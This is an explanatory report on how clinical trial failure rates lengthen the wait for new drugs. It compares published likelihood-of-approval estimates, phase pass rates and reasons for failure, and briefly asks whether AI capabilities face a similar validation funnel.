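# How clinical trial failure rates lengthen drug development, and whether AI faces a similar funnel

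## How a drug reaches approval, and why development times leave out failures

Drug development is the work of turning a substance that looks promising in the laboratory into a medicine that doctors may prescribe. Most of that work is testing, and most substances that enter testing never become medicines. The question "how long does it take?" can therefore mean either how long a successful drug took, or how long someone starting today should expect to wait for a successful drug when nobody yet knows which candidate will work.

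Published development times cover only drugs that succeed. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) gives 8 to 10 years from the first study in humans to approval, and an average of 14 years from the initial idea to launch. A drug that fails has no approval or launch date, so it cannot be included in these figures. Suppose that three candidates for a disease fail one after another over twelve years, and that a fourth then enters trials and succeeds in nine. The statistics would record a development time of nine years for the fourth drug, although patients with the disease waited twenty-one years for a treatment.

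The nine-year figure is correct, but most people who ask how long a treatment will take want something closer to the twenty-one-year figure. To get from one to the other, they need to know how often candidates fail, how far candidates get before failing, and whether anyone was already working on the next candidate when one failed.

### From the laboratory to the first human test

A drug candidate can fail long before any human takes it. In drug discovery, scientists search for or create compounds that might become medicines, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *From Lab Bench to Bedside* (2014). These compounds then go through extensive preclinical testing in the laboratory and on animals. Preclinical studies are usually small, but Biotility's *Drug Development Overview* stresses that they must provide detailed information on dosing and toxicity. Researchers also work out how the body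 absorbs and metabolises the drug and how best to give it, and they test it on different animal species, according to a Florida Department of Health factsheet. *Understanding the Drug Development Process*, from The Scientist, estimates that discovery takes about six years and preclinical work about two to three.

In the United States, the developer, or sponsor, must then submit an Investigational New Drug application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research, the application includes animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, study plans for the proposed trials, and data from any earlier research on humans. A review team, including a medical officer, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist, has 30 days to respond. It can let the trial begin or impose a clinical hold, for instance because volunteers would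 face an unreasonable risk or because the application contains too little information about the risks. Holds are rare, and the agency more often sends comments meant to improve the trial. A local institutional review board must also review the plan before anyone takes the drug, according to the FDA's account of drug review.

At this point, the FDA decides whether it is reasonably safe to go on. It may take years to learn whether the drug has any effect on the disease.

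### Three phases and a review

Human trials have three phases, followed by the regulator's review. The participant details and study lengths below for each phase come from the FDA's guide, and the review length is The Scientist's estimate.

| Stage | Who takes part | Length | What researchers or reviewers ask | What decision follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | How much of the drug can the body tolerate, and what are the acute side effects? | The sponsor moves to a larger group of patients, or stops |
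| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Are there signs of an effect on the disease, and what side effects do patients have? | The sponsor commits to large trials, or stops |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does the drug benefit a specific population, and does it do rarer or slower harm? | The sponsor applies for approval, or stops |
| Regulatory review | No new participants | About 6 to 12 months | Is the evidence of safety and effectiveness good enough? | The regulator approves the drug, or does not |

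In Phase I, researchers start from the animal data and adjust the dose as they see how people react. The volunteers are usually healthy, though a cancer drug is tested in patients with the cancer it targets. Researchers may see early hints of effectiveness, but *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, by the pharmaceutical data company Norstella, describes Phase I as largely a safety hurdle.

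In Phase II, researchers give the drug to a sizeable group of people who have the disease. According to the FDA's guide, the purpose is to study efficacy and side effects, but these studies are too small to show whether the drug will be beneficial. A sponsor can use results from a few hundred patients to decide whether a large trial is worth running and how to design it, but can't use them to prove benefit to a regulator. Sponsors can also ask the FDA at this point for guidance on designing Phase III. Norstella considers Phase II the hardest phase to pass, and often the right place to stop a programme with confidence.

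Phase III can supply that proof, and it provides most of the safety data. Its size matters for safety because small trials often miss uncommon harms. A side effect that affects one person in a thousand has about an 8% chance of appearing at least once among 80 volunteers, and about a 95% chance among 3,000.

The phases run in order partly to protect people, since only a few are exposed when the least is known about the drug, and partly because researchers need Phase I findings to design Phase II and Phase II data to write the protocols for Phase III. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, published by Asimov Press, distinguishes two functions of trials, which are validation (confirming that a drug works and is safe) and learning (gathering data about the disease and the compound). A sponsor that felt certain of its drug would still need trials to gather those data.

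The phase lengths given are for single studies, and a drug often needs several. The 18 large companies that Schuhmacher and colleagues examined ran 8,281 Phase I trials on 2,092 active ingredients between 2006 and 2022, or about four per ingredient. This is probably one reason the study lengths add up to less than the 8 to 10 years that the same authors give for the whole process.

To seek approval, a sponsor files a new drug application with all its animal and human data. According to the FDA's guide, it must have adequate data from two large, controlled trials before filing. After approval, in Phase IV, researchers follow several thousand patients to monitor safety while the drug is on the market. Success rates and development times normally cover only the stages up to approval.

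### Programmes, attempts and restarts

A drug's failure rate depends on whether we count drugs or programmes, where a *programme* is one drug in development for one disease. *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs* (Hay, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that develops an antibody against four cancers. The antibody gets from Phase I to Phase III in all four, then fails in three and succeeds in one. That is one success out of one if we count drugs, but one out of four if we count programmes. The second figure is nearer to the experience of patients, since people with the other three cancers still have no new drug.

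Schuhmacher and colleagues instead used the active ingredient as their unit. They looked for each ingredient's first approval and did not count further diseases. Both choices are valid, but the resulting percentages are not interchangeable.

An *attempt* is one programme's passage through trials, from entering Phase I to approval or abandonment. *Attrition* is the loss of candidates during development for any reason, medical or not. In the definition Schuhmacher and colleagues use, a successful candidate meets the regulator's standards and its sponsor's own benchmarks for efficacy, safety and market. A drug that works therefore counts as a failure in these statistics if its sponsor drops it because it would not sell.

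The *phase transition rate* is the share of programmes in one phase that move on to the next. The *likelihood of approval*, written *P*, is the probability that a programme entering Phase I eventually wins approval. To see how the two relate, take an imaginary process with only two phases, each of which passes half of the programmes that enter it. Of 16 programmes, 8 reach the second phase and 4 win approval. So

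P = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4,

even though no single phase rejects more than half. The multiplication does not require the phases to be independent of each other, because the second rate already describes only those programmes that survived the first phase. Real programmes have to pass three phases and a review, which makes four rates to multiply, and the usual figure for *P* is about one in ten, with Norstella's recent estimate lower still.

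Multiplying phase success rates assumes that every programme goes through every phase in turn. Schuhmacher and colleagues point out that sponsors increasingly merge two phases into one seamless trial or skip from Phase I to Phase III, which phase-by-phase calculations fail to capture. Their method avoids this problem by comparing the number of drugs that entered trials with the number approved, but it does not show in which phase the others dropped out.

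Converting probabilities of success into waiting times requires a duration. The *successful run time*, *D*, is the time from entering Phase I to approval for a candidate that succeeds. A *restart* means beginning again with a new candidate after one fails. The *time multiplier* is the expected wait for a first approval, including time spent on failures, divided by *D*.

Let each phase of the imaginary process take one year, and let a single team make one attempt at a time, restarting at once after each failure. *D* is two years. With *P* at one in four, the team needs four attempts on average. In a typical set of four, two fail after one year, one fails after two years, and one succeeds after two years:

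1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 years.

The time multiplier is 6 / 2 = 3. It is lower than the number of attempts, four, because half of all attempts end early and take only a year each. A historian who averaged the development times of approved drugs would get two years, since each took two years, and would miss the four years spent on failed attempts.

### Losses before Phase I

All of these quantities start the count at Phase I, so *P* leaves out preclinical losses. This starting point is customary in the field. Kimmitt and Vieira (2020) reviewed research on pharmaceutical timeframes and success rates and found that most of it deals with the clinical stage.

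Many compounds are lost early in development. The Pew Charitable Trusts write of some 5,000 to 10,000 that do not make it through the process. This number is a poor guide to lost time, because a laboratory can screen many molecules at once and discard most of them quickly. The delay after a failure depends on whether another candidate is ready. If so, the restart can begin at Phase I; otherwise developers have to return to preclinical work, which takes two to three years on The Scientist's figures, or all the way to discovery.

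Suppose the imaginary process also starts with a one-year preclinical stage, which again half of the candidates pass, and the single team still works on one candidate at a time. Each entry into Phase I now takes two years of preclinical work on average, one for a candidate that fails and one for a candidate that passes. An approval takes four entries on average, so the preclinical stage adds eight years and the expected wait rises from 6 years to 14, although *P*, which is counted from Phase I, is still one in four.

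### Why drug development enters debates on AI timelines

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI systems will reach some high level of capability or economic influence. Some people who expect long timelines argue from the lag between invention and use in fields such as pharmaceuticals. They argue that medicines take many years to get from a laboratory result to a patient because the decisive tests involve people, who would be put at risk if the tests were hurried much. AI systems that do consequential work will need comparable real-world tests, they say, so their capabilities will also take a long time to mature, however good the early results look. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case of this type in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They name drug testing among the experiments whose social costs put hard limits on how fast AI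 could advance scientific knowledge, and they expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. Much of their case concerns applications and adoption, and they hold that it stands even if progress in AI methods speeds up arbitrarily. They also give an example in which capability itself matured slowly: self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round of driving and learning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), medical AI often takes three to five years to go from human-level diagnostic accuracy in research settings to widespread deployment. A drug lag measured on approved drugs leaves out the attempts that failed first, and including them makes the lag longer. Whether the longer figure applies to AI depends on whether AI capabilities pass through a similar *validation funnel*, a sequence of tests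 that each remove a share of the candidates.

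## How many candidates survive each phase

Hay and colleagues estimated in 2014 that 10.4% of drug programmes entering Phase I would end in approval, and Norstella credits them with establishing the rule of thumb that one in ten candidates succeeds. They used Biomedtracker, a commercial database of drug programmes that now belongs to Norstella's subsidiary Citeline. Each later analysis of the same database has produced a lower figure. In 2016, the American biotechnology trade association BIO reported 9.6% for 2006–2015. BIO and its partners then reported 7.9% for 2011–2020, and Norstella's figure for 2014–2023 is 6.7%.

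Two other studies found higher rates. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, traced 41,040 industry programmes through trial records from 2000 to 2015 and found that 13.8% led to approval. Schuhmacher and colleagues counted active ingredients at 18 large companies and found an average of 14.3%.

Some studies also give a rate for *lead indications*, which counts each drug once instead of once per disease. A drug's lead indication is usually the disease for which it has advanced furthest in development. Studies that calculate rates "phase by phase" multiply the pass rates of the separate phases, while those that work "path by path" follow each programme from start to finish.

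| Study | Period | Sample | Unit counted | Method | Likelihood of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues | 2003–2011 | 7,372 programmes, 835 companies | Programme | Phase by phase | 10.4% |
| Hay and colleagues | 2003–2011 | Same data | Lead indication | Phase by phase | 15.3% |
| BIO | 2006–2015 | 7,455 programmes, 1,103 companies | Programme | Phase by phase | 9.6% |
| BIO and partners, 2021 report | 2011–2020 | 9,704 programmes, 1,779 companies | Programme | Phase by phase | 7.9% |
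| Norstella | 2014–2023 | 10,954 programmes | Programme | Phase by phase | 6.7% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | 41,040 programmes | Programme | Path by path | 13.8% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | Same data | Programme | Phase by phase | 6.9% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | 16,467 lead indications | Lead indication | Path by path | 21.6% |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | 2006–2022 | 2,092 ingredients, 18 companies | Active ingredient, first approval | Approvals divided by ingredients in trials | 14.3% |

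Estimates of waiting times depend heavily on which of these figures is used. One approval takes about 15 programmes on average at a success rate of 6.7%, about seven at 13.8%, and fewer than five at 21.6%.

The 14.3% entry is an average of company rates, so Eisai, with 38 ingredients, counts as much as Pfizer, with 234. Pooling the companies gives 274 approvals from 2,092 ingredients, or 13.1%.

The 13.8% comes from an article by Wong, Siah and Lo, who later corrected it. Their *Corrigendum* (2018) attributes wrong numbers in two tables to an Excel formatting problem. It lists errors in the rates for passing from Phase II to Phase III and from Phase III to approval, but not in the overall 13.8%. One circulating version of the article still shows signs of the problem, since its phase-by-phase rates (38.8%, 38.2% and 59.0%) multiply to 8.7%, not the stated 6.9%. The overall figures still look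 usable, but relying on that version's rates for the later phases would be unwise.

Most of these estimates also rely on data from one company, Citeline, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent. Wong and colleagues used Trialtrove and Pharmaprojects, which are Citeline products, as is Biomedtracker. Schuhmacher and colleagues instead used the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov and the FDA's website.

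### From 1,000 programmes to 67 approvals

Norstella's figures give the most recent view of where programmes drop out. Its rates for Phase I, Phase II, Phase III and regulatory review multiply to

P = 0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067.

Of 1,000 programmes that enter Phase I, 473 reach Phase II, 132 reach Phase III, 73 reach the regulator and 67 win approval. Phase II has the lowest pass rate, but more programmes fail in Phase I (527, compared with 341 in Phase II) because more enter it.

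A programme's chance of approval rises from 6.7% on entering Phase I to 14% on entering Phase II, 50% on entering Phase III and 92% once the sponsor has applied for approval. A success rate therefore means little unless its starting point is given. Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations*, estimate that 6.6% of candidates from smaller listed companies and 8.5% of those from the largest ever receive FDA approval. These rates appear to be measured from discovery, before any animal testing, so they would be higher if measured from Phase I and don't confirm Norstella's similar figure.

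The 1,000 programmes are also hypothetical. Norstella's rates are for each phase between 2014 and 2023, and many of the programmes in Phase III at the start of that period had entered Phase I years earlier, under different conditions. Statisticians calculate life expectancy in the same way, by combining this year's death rates at every age into the lifetime of an imaginary person. If Phase I has recently become harder to pass, the programmes that now get through it may do better in Phase III than older ones did, and 6.7% would be too low for a programme that starts today. If the later phases are also getting harder, 6.7% would be too high.

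### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the success rate differ partly because some count every disease a drug is tested for, while others count only its lead indication, the disease for which it got furthest in development. Hay and colleagues counted every disease, partly because the FDA requires trial evidence for each disease it approves a drug for. Counting only lead indications raised their estimate from 10.4% to 15.3%, and Wong and colleagues' estimate from 13.8% to 21.6%. Some rise is almost inevitable, because counting only lead indications excludes many of a drug's failures.

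Cancer accounts for most of this effect. In Wong and colleagues' data, cancer has 17,368 programmes for 3,107 lead indications, or more than five for each, compared with fewer than two for all other diseases together. Success in cancer is 3.4% across all programmes but 11.4% for lead indications. Outside cancer the two rates are close, at 20.9% and 23.4%. The distinction therefore matters much more for a cancer drug than for a heart drug, and 3.4% is the more relevant figure for patients with one particular cancer.

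The counting method matters even more, and a small example shows how. Suppose 20 programmes enter Phase I. Ten of them go on to Phase II, four of those go on to Phase III, and two win approval. The true rate is 2/20, or 10%. Now suppose that the database has no Phase II record for two of the four programmes that reached Phase III, perhaps because their sponsors merged two phases into one trial. An analyst who works phase by phase sees 8 of 20 programmes enter Phase II, 2 of those 8 enter Phase III, and 2 of the 4 programmes in Phase III win approval:

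8/20 × 2/8 × 2/4 = 5%.

An analyst who works path by path reasons that a programme in Phase III must have got past Phase II somehow, and so fills in the missing step. Counting 2 approvals from 20 starts then gives an approval rate of 10%.

Wong and colleagues found the same twofold gap in real data, with estimates of 13.8% path by path and 6.9% phase by phase. They prefer the higher figure, arguing that it better represents actual approval rates when records of some transitions are missing. Some companies skip Phase II, as Biogen did with its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Wong and colleagues consider it reasonable to count such a drug as having passed Phase II, because companies usually skip the phase on the basis of strong Phase I data.

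But filling gaps in the records introduces its own bias. A programme that appears in Phase II without a Phase I record is counted as a Phase I success, while one that failed in an unrecorded Phase I is not counted at all. The authors assume that their records are fairly complete because medical journals and regulators require registration before they will consider a trial. But a company whose drug has failed early may want neither a publication nor an approval, so this argument is weakest for failed trials. The 13.8% is therefore probably somewhat too high.

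The 6.9% is probably too low. Hay and colleagues and BIO also worked phase by phase, over largely overlapping years, and got about 10%. Their data came from Biomedtracker, whose staff monitor programmes and enter the data themselves. Wong and colleagues used an algorithm to infer each programme's history from trial records, which are likely to have more gaps. A rate of around 10% for the 2000s and early 2010s, counted by programme, fits this evidence reasonably well.

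Companies can abandon a drug without announcing it, so every method also has to decide how to count programmes with no recorded ending. Suppose 100 programmes have entered Phase I, of which 10 have won approval, 60 have clearly ended without it, and the outcomes of the other 30 are not public. The approval rate is 14% (10/70) if those 30 are left out and 10% if they are counted as failures.

Wong and colleagues count a programme as terminated if nothing follows within a set time after its last known trial ends: 360 days for Phase I, 540 days for Phase II and 900 days for Phase III. The Phase III deadline allows about six months to prepare an application, six months for the FDA to decide whether to review it, and 18 months for a verdict. A shorter deadline would count some slow programmes as failures, while a longer one would miss some that had been abandoned.

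Programmes that really are still running cause a different problem, because failures tend to come sooner than approvals. Five years after a group of programmes starts, many may have failed and none may have reached approval, so the success rate among finished programmes would be zero. Norstella reduces this problem, but does not remove it, by using ten-year windows, which it describes as the typical length of clinical development. Aryal and colleagues avoid it with a competing-risks model, which estimates how likely a programme is at each moment to advance or to stop. This model uses the time an unfinished programme has already spent in a phase, without requiring a guess about its outcome.

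Finally, the samples contain different companies. Hay and colleagues studied mostly biotechnology firms, while Schuhmacher and colleagues studied 18 of the world's largest drug companies. Large companies buy many of their drugs from small ones, and 65% of the new drugs that the FDA approved for major companies between 2015 and 2021 originated outside those companies. A drug bought after it has done well in a small firm's early trials has fewer chances left to fail, and drugs that failed at the small firm and were never sold stay out of the sample. This probably pushes the 14.3% up. The study also pushes the figure down by counting drugs still in trials in 2022 among the 2,092 ingredients, although they had not yet had the chance to win approval.

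Company rates in that sample range from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. AbbVie's rate is low partly because only a drug's first approval counts, and AbbVie put much of its effort into new uses for Humira, an anti-inflammatory drug with eight approved uses in adults and four in children.

### Differences between diseases

The likelihood of approval varies about fourfold between disease areas. In Norstella's data for 2014–2023, it is highest in haematology (blood disorders), at 19.1%, followed by dermatology at 17.0% and metabolic disease at 14.8%. It is 8.4% in infectious disease, 6.0% in cardiovascular disease and 5.3% in neurology. Oncology, at 4.7%, and respiratory disease, at 4.5%, have the lowest rates. An approval therefore takes about five programmes on average in haematology and about 22 in respiratory disease.

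Norstella attributes the spread to how well scientists understand each disease, whether there are accepted ways to measure improvement, how many companies are competing and what regulators require. Competition is especially strong in cancer, where many companies work on similar drugs and drop those that would not stand out on the market. The 4.7% therefore understates how often a cancer drug has a useful effect.

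Every dataset shows a low success rate for cancer. Wong and colleagues found 3.4%, and *Estimating clinical trial success rates and related parameters in oncology*, which covers 24,448 programmes between 2005 and 2018, gives 3.3%. Annual figures vary much more. Wong and colleagues' estimate was 1.7% in 2012, 2.5% in 2014 and 8.3% in 2015, but the later study suggests that the 2015 rise did not last.

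Other rankings are less consistent between studies. Cardiovascular programmes succeeded 25.5% of the time in Wong and colleagues' data, well above the 13.8% average, but were slightly below average in Norstella's. Ophthalmology (eye disease) was above average in both, though its rate was 32.6% in Wong and colleagues' data and 11.2% in Norstella's. The studies cover different periods and use different methods, so these gaps do not measure a decline, and a disease-specific rate from one study should not be combined with an overall rate from another.

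### Whether success rates are falling

The 6.7% that Norstella calls an all-time low is the lowest success rate in the Biomedtracker series, but older data include a lower one. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collected failure rates from 25 publications covering 60 partly overlapping periods between 1963 and 2017. Converted to success rates, its averages are about 10% for the 1960s, 19% for the 1970s, just over 20% for the 1980s, 12% for the 1990s, and 9% for both the 2000s and the 2010s. The lowest single figure is for 333 new compounds from American-owned companies in 1963–1966, of which only 1.8% won approval.

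So success rates have risen as well as fallen, and the one-in-ten rate isn't fixed. The higher rates of the 1970s and 1980s call for some caution, however. The synthesis weights studies equally, whether they cover 64 compounds or thousands, and its 1980s average rests on eight data points. Early researchers mostly surveyed companies about a few hundred compounds or fewer, while later ones used large databases, several of which count a drug once for each disease it is tested against. Counting this way would lower the measured rate even if drugs performed as well as before.

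Sources can also disagree about the same years. For roughly the 1990s, one study in the synthesis found 11% success at ten American and European firms, and another found 19% at the ten largest American firms by sales. Several of the synthesis's authors belong to organisations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing. The team registered its protocol in advance, and the published dispute over the work concerns what causes the failures. In a reply to a critic, *Six decades of evidence* restates the range of failure rates as roughly 80% to 91%.

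The recent decline is easier to examine because the four Biomedtracker analyses count the same unit in the same way. The table combines Phase III with regulatory review because some published comparisons do not separate them.

| Period | Pass Phase I | Pass Phase II | Pass Phase III and review | Approval, once in Phase II | Approval, from Phase I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2011 | 64.5% | 32.4% | 50.0% | 16.2% | 10.4% |
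| 2006–2015 | 63.2% | 30.7% | 49.6% | 15.2% | 9.6% |
| 2011–2020 | 52.0% | 28.9% | 52.4% | 15.1% | 7.9% |
| 2014–2023 | 47.3% | 28.0% | 50.5% | 14.1% | 6.7% |

In proportional terms, Phase I accounts for about 70% of the drop in the approval rate from 10.4% to 6.7%. The share of programmes passing Phase I fell from almost two-thirds in the earliest period to less than half in the latest. The chance of approval for a programme that reached Phase II fell modestly, from 16.2% to 14.1%. Measured over shorter windows, the Phase I pass rate fell further, from over 75% in 2006–2008 to under 40% in 2021–2023.

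Norstella attributes the additional Phase I failures to more demanding trials. Companies increasingly enrol patients instead of healthy volunteers and look for early biological signs that the drug works, so they can stop a weak programme before paying for larger trials. If so, many of the additional failures are drugs that would once have failed in Phase II. This probably explains part of the increase, but it cannot explain all of it, because the Phase II pass rate fell from 32.4% to 28.0%. If Phase I were only catching drugs that would have failed in Phase II, a larger share of the remaining programmes would pass Phase II.

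A shift towards cancer drugs, which have a low success rate and make up a growing share of programmes, may also have lowered the overall rate, but success outside cancer must have fallen too. For 2006–2015, BIO gives a likelihood of approval of 11.9% outside cancer, and Wong and colleagues cite its cancer figure as 5.1%. If neither rate had changed, cancer would have to make up about three-quarters of all programmes to bring the overall rate down to 6.7%. In the data of Wong and colleagues, it made up 42%. Even if cancer made up half of Norstella's programmes, the other half would have succeeded only about 8.7% of the time. These calculations are approximate, because a rate that comes from multiplying phases is not an exact average across diseases, but the gap is too large for that to change the conclusion.

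That leaves changes in what companies attempt within each field, and Norstella gives two. Companies have taken on harder problems, such as Alzheimer's disease and a severe form of fatty liver disease, where earlier drugs mostly failed. As money has flowed into the industry, more companies have also pursued the same ideas, so more of them drop a drug because a rival's is ahead. Failures on harder problems lengthen the wait for a treatment, but dropping a drug that trails a rival's often doesn't, because the rival's drug may be about to reach patients anyway. The success rate can therefore fall while the wait for the first drug stays the same or even gets shorter. Norstella does not say how much each change contributes.

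Other data show a decline and then a partial recovery, rather than a steady decline. *Trends in clinical success rates*, by Smietana, Siatkowski and Møller, puts the chance of getting from Phase I to launch at 16.4% for 1996–1999, 10.8% for 2000–2003, 10.0% for 2004–2007, 7.5% for 2008–2011 and 11.6% for 2012–2014. Biomedtracker's long windows would largely smooth out a rebound like this. Its last two windows also share seven years, so they are far from independent.

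Endpoints News' *PhI may still be a killing field of failure* describes an analysis by the data company CMR International of 30 large and medium-sized companies between 2010 and 2018. The chance of success improved substantially in Phase III and slightly in Phase II, while drugs entering the clinic still succeeded at a consistently low rate. This is more consistent with the relatively stable late phases in the table than with a general collapse. However, the analysis ends in 2018, and Norstella reports that Phase III success dipped in 2021–2023.

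Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) gives an average success rate of 42% for a group of diseases, up from 31% in 2024. The 42% is not comparable with the 6.7%, and the rise gives no reason to think that the likelihood of approval has recovered, because the report counts completed trials rather than programmes that reach approval. A drug can have several positive trials and still fail. The average also covers only diseases with at least 25 positive trials, so it rarely includes a disease in which nearly everything fails.

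## Why candidates fail, and how late the failure shows

Companies drop drugs for four main reasons. A drug may lack efficacy, meaning patients who take it do no better than those who don't. It may cause too much harm. It may have poor pharmacokinetics, meaning the body absorbs too little of it or breaks it down too fast for it to work. Or the company may have a business reason, such as wanting to spend the money on another drug or leave a crowded market.

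The reason for a failure affects how much of the work the next attempt can reuse. If a drug breaks down too fast, chemists can look for a more stable compound that acts on the same target (the molecule in the body, usually a protein, through which the drug works). If the target turns out to have no role in the disease, the next attempt needs a different target and can reuse little of the earlier work.

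### What stops drugs in Phases II and III

Lack of efficacy was the most common reason for late failures in the years around 2010. *Phase II failures* covers 108 programmes that failed in Phase II between 2008 and 2010, of which 87 had a stated reason. Insufficient efficacy accounted for 51% of those 87, strategic reasons for 29% and safety for 19%. *Phase II and phase III failures* (Harrison, 2016) likewise attributes about half of the failures in those two phases between 2013 and 2015 to lack of efficacy.

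Filipova and colleagues also collected reasons for failure from 36 datasets covering 1963 to 2016. On average, 77% of failures had biological causes (efficacy, safety or pharmacokinetics), and the share stayed between 71% and 84% in every decade. The other 23.5% includes failures for which the company gave no reason, so it does not measure business decisions alone.

In more recent counts, business decisions are the most common reason for stopping trials. Epistemic AI (2026) analysed 3,180 Phase II and III trials that sponsors terminated between 2013 and 2023. The termination rate rose from 11% to 22% over that period, while safety and operational problems stayed about as common. Most of the increase came from mergers, changes of priority and other business reasons, which overtook lack of efficacy as the leading cause. AdisInsight's *Discontinued and Suspended clinical trials in 2024* reports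 that 226 trials were stopped for strategic reasons between January and July of that year, and 65 for failing to show efficacy or safety.

Phase II attrition has risen particularly sharply. Fierce Biotech's *Phase 2 attrition jumps amid widespread scale-back in overall clinical trial activity* reports the data company Phesi's finding that sponsors terminated 28% of Phase II trials in 2023, 42% above the average for the previous five years. SelectScience's *Breast cancer tops most-studied diseases list for fourth year* (2025) gives Phesi's figure for 2024 as one in three. Phesi and Epistemic AI both sell data services to drug companies, but they agree on the direction of the trend, and Epistemic AI's analysis appeared in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*.

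These counts can understate how often drugs fail for lack of efficacy, because a trial counts as terminated only if it stops early, and a drug can also fail in a trial that runs to completion. Suppose nine drugs fail in Phase II. Six complete their trials and show no benefit, one trial stops early because the interim results are hopeless, and two stop early after a merger. Lack of efficacy explains seven of the nine failed drugs but only one of the three terminated trials.

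Many trials also stop for reasons that have little to do with the drug. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* sorted 28,561 stopped trials by the reason given in a public registry. Too few participants was the most common reason, at 36.7%, compared with 7.6% for negative results and 3.4% for safety. Safety problems were relatively more common in Phase I, and negative results in Phases II and III. *Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials* found a similar pattern among 2,202 stopped trials. Low recruitment was the stated reason for 43.0%, a sponsor or business decision for 11.9%, and futility (little chance of showing a benefit) for 8.4%.

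A sponsor's stated reason for stopping a trial can also leave out others. In the cardiovascular review, two-thirds of the trials that stopped for a sponsor or business decision had enrolled less than 80% of the participants they planned for. A company might see a weak effect in Phase II, conclude that the drug would never repay the cost of Phase III, and report a strategic decision. Sponsors gave no specific reason for 24.1% of the trials terminated between 2010 and 2021, according to Clinical Trials Arena. Lack of efficacy therefore probably contributes to more failures than the recent counts suggest.

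When a company drops a drug for purely business reasons, it remains unknown whether the drug works. Another company could resume development from the phase where it stopped, which would save years over starting again, but patients gain nothing if nobody does.

### How laboratories learned to catch pharmacokinetic failures

Pharmacokinetics was once a leading cause of failure. Between 1991 and 2000, its share of failures fell from about 40% to about 10%. Laboratories had developed better tests and computer models of how a drug enters the body, spreads through it and leaves it, and the test results carried over well to people. Chemists could then discard or fix unsuitable compounds before any trial. Companies later moved more toxicity research into the discovery stage too, and there were early signs that fewer drugs failed in trials because of toxicity.

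Efficacy did not improve in the same way. Between 2008 and 2015, lack of efficacy consistently accounted for about 50–60% of failures in Phases II and III. That high share does not prove that drugs had become less effective, because when one cause of failure becomes less common, the others make up a larger share of the rest. But solving the pharmacokinetic problem did not raise the overall success rate, which was lower on average in the 2000s than in the 1990s, according to Filipova and colleagues. Many of the drugs that no longer failed on pharmacokinetics must have failed for another reason.

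### Why Phase II is the hardest step

Phase II has the lowest pass rate in Norstella's data, mainly because it is usually the first real test of whether the target matters in human disease. Before then, researchers have seen the drug work only in cells, tissue or animals with an imitation of the disease. Phase I adds little evidence of efficacy, because healthy volunteers have no disease to treat and the groups are small. A drug can therefore reach its target, cause no harm and pass every earlier test even if the target has nothing to do with the human disease.

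A team that starts with the wrong protein may need about a decade to find out, because years of discovery and preclinical work come before the first trial.

The cost of Phase III trials adds to the number of failures in Phase II. Epistemic AI put that cost at $50 million to $250 million per drug, so a company with doubts has good reason to stop before Phase III. Companies try to stop even earlier. McKinsey's *How biopharmaceutical leaders optimize their portfolio strategies* found that about half of the drugs that leading companies dropped in 2019 and 2024 were in Phase I, and the rest were further along.

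### How a 5% error rate can produce 93% wrong targets

Preclinical research could send many wrong targets into trials even if every experiment met the usual statistical standard. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* (Hingorani, Kuan and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many. It assumes that, of the roughly 20,000 human genes that code for proteins, an average of 100 play a causal role in any given disease. One in every 200 protein–disease pairings would then be causal.

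If researchers tested all 20,000 proteins against a single disease, experiments with 80% power would detect 80% of the real relationships. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the experiments would also wrongly report a relationship for 5% of the proteins that have none.

| | Causal pairings | Non-causal pairings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |
| Positive result | 80 | 995 | 1,075 |
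| Negative result | 20 | 18,905 | 18,925 |

The *false discovery rate* is the share of positive results that are wrong:

995 / 1,075 = 92.6%.

A 5% error rate sounds strict, but here it applies to 199 times as many wrong pairings as right ones. In general, if γ is the share of pairings that are causal, α the false-positive rate and 1 − β the power, then

false discovery rate = α(1 − γ) / [(1 − β)γ + α(1 − γ)].

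Hingorani and colleagues point out that laboratory studies are often too small to reach their intended power. At 20% power, only 20 of the same search's 1,015 positive results would be real targets, and the other 98% would be false.

### What changes when the assumptions are relaxed

The 92.6% false discovery rate is close to the failure rate of drugs in trials, and Hingorani and colleagues argue that false discoveries probably explain much of that failure. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the false discovery rate depends heavily on the number of causal genes per disease, which nobody knows well. The rate is 99.2% with 10 causal genes instead of 100, and 54.3% with 1,000. Hingorani and colleagues also estimate that drugs can act on only about 4,000 of the 20,000 proteins, and the rate rises to 98.4% if a protein has to be both causal and within reach of a drug to count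 as a true discovery.

The calculation also assumes that researchers choose pairings at random, but they choose much better than that. Constantin (2025), in *Measuring Drug Target Success*, notes that most drug development uses targets that have already succeeded in other drugs, and for a new target, researchers usually have some evidence from genetics, animals or cells.

Hingorani and colleagues checked this assumption by working backwards from published success rates of 40% in preclinical development and 10% in trials. Let *g* be the share of programmes entering trials with a correct target. If trials pass 80% of the correct targets and 5% of the wrong ones, then

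0.8*g* + 0.05(1 − *g*) = 0.10,

which gives *g* = 6.7%, or one programme in 15. The authors then estimated that between 3% and 13% of the targets in preclinical research are correct, depending on the power of the experiments. That is 6.5 to 26.5 times better than a random pick, yet 93% of the programmes entering trials would still have the wrong target.

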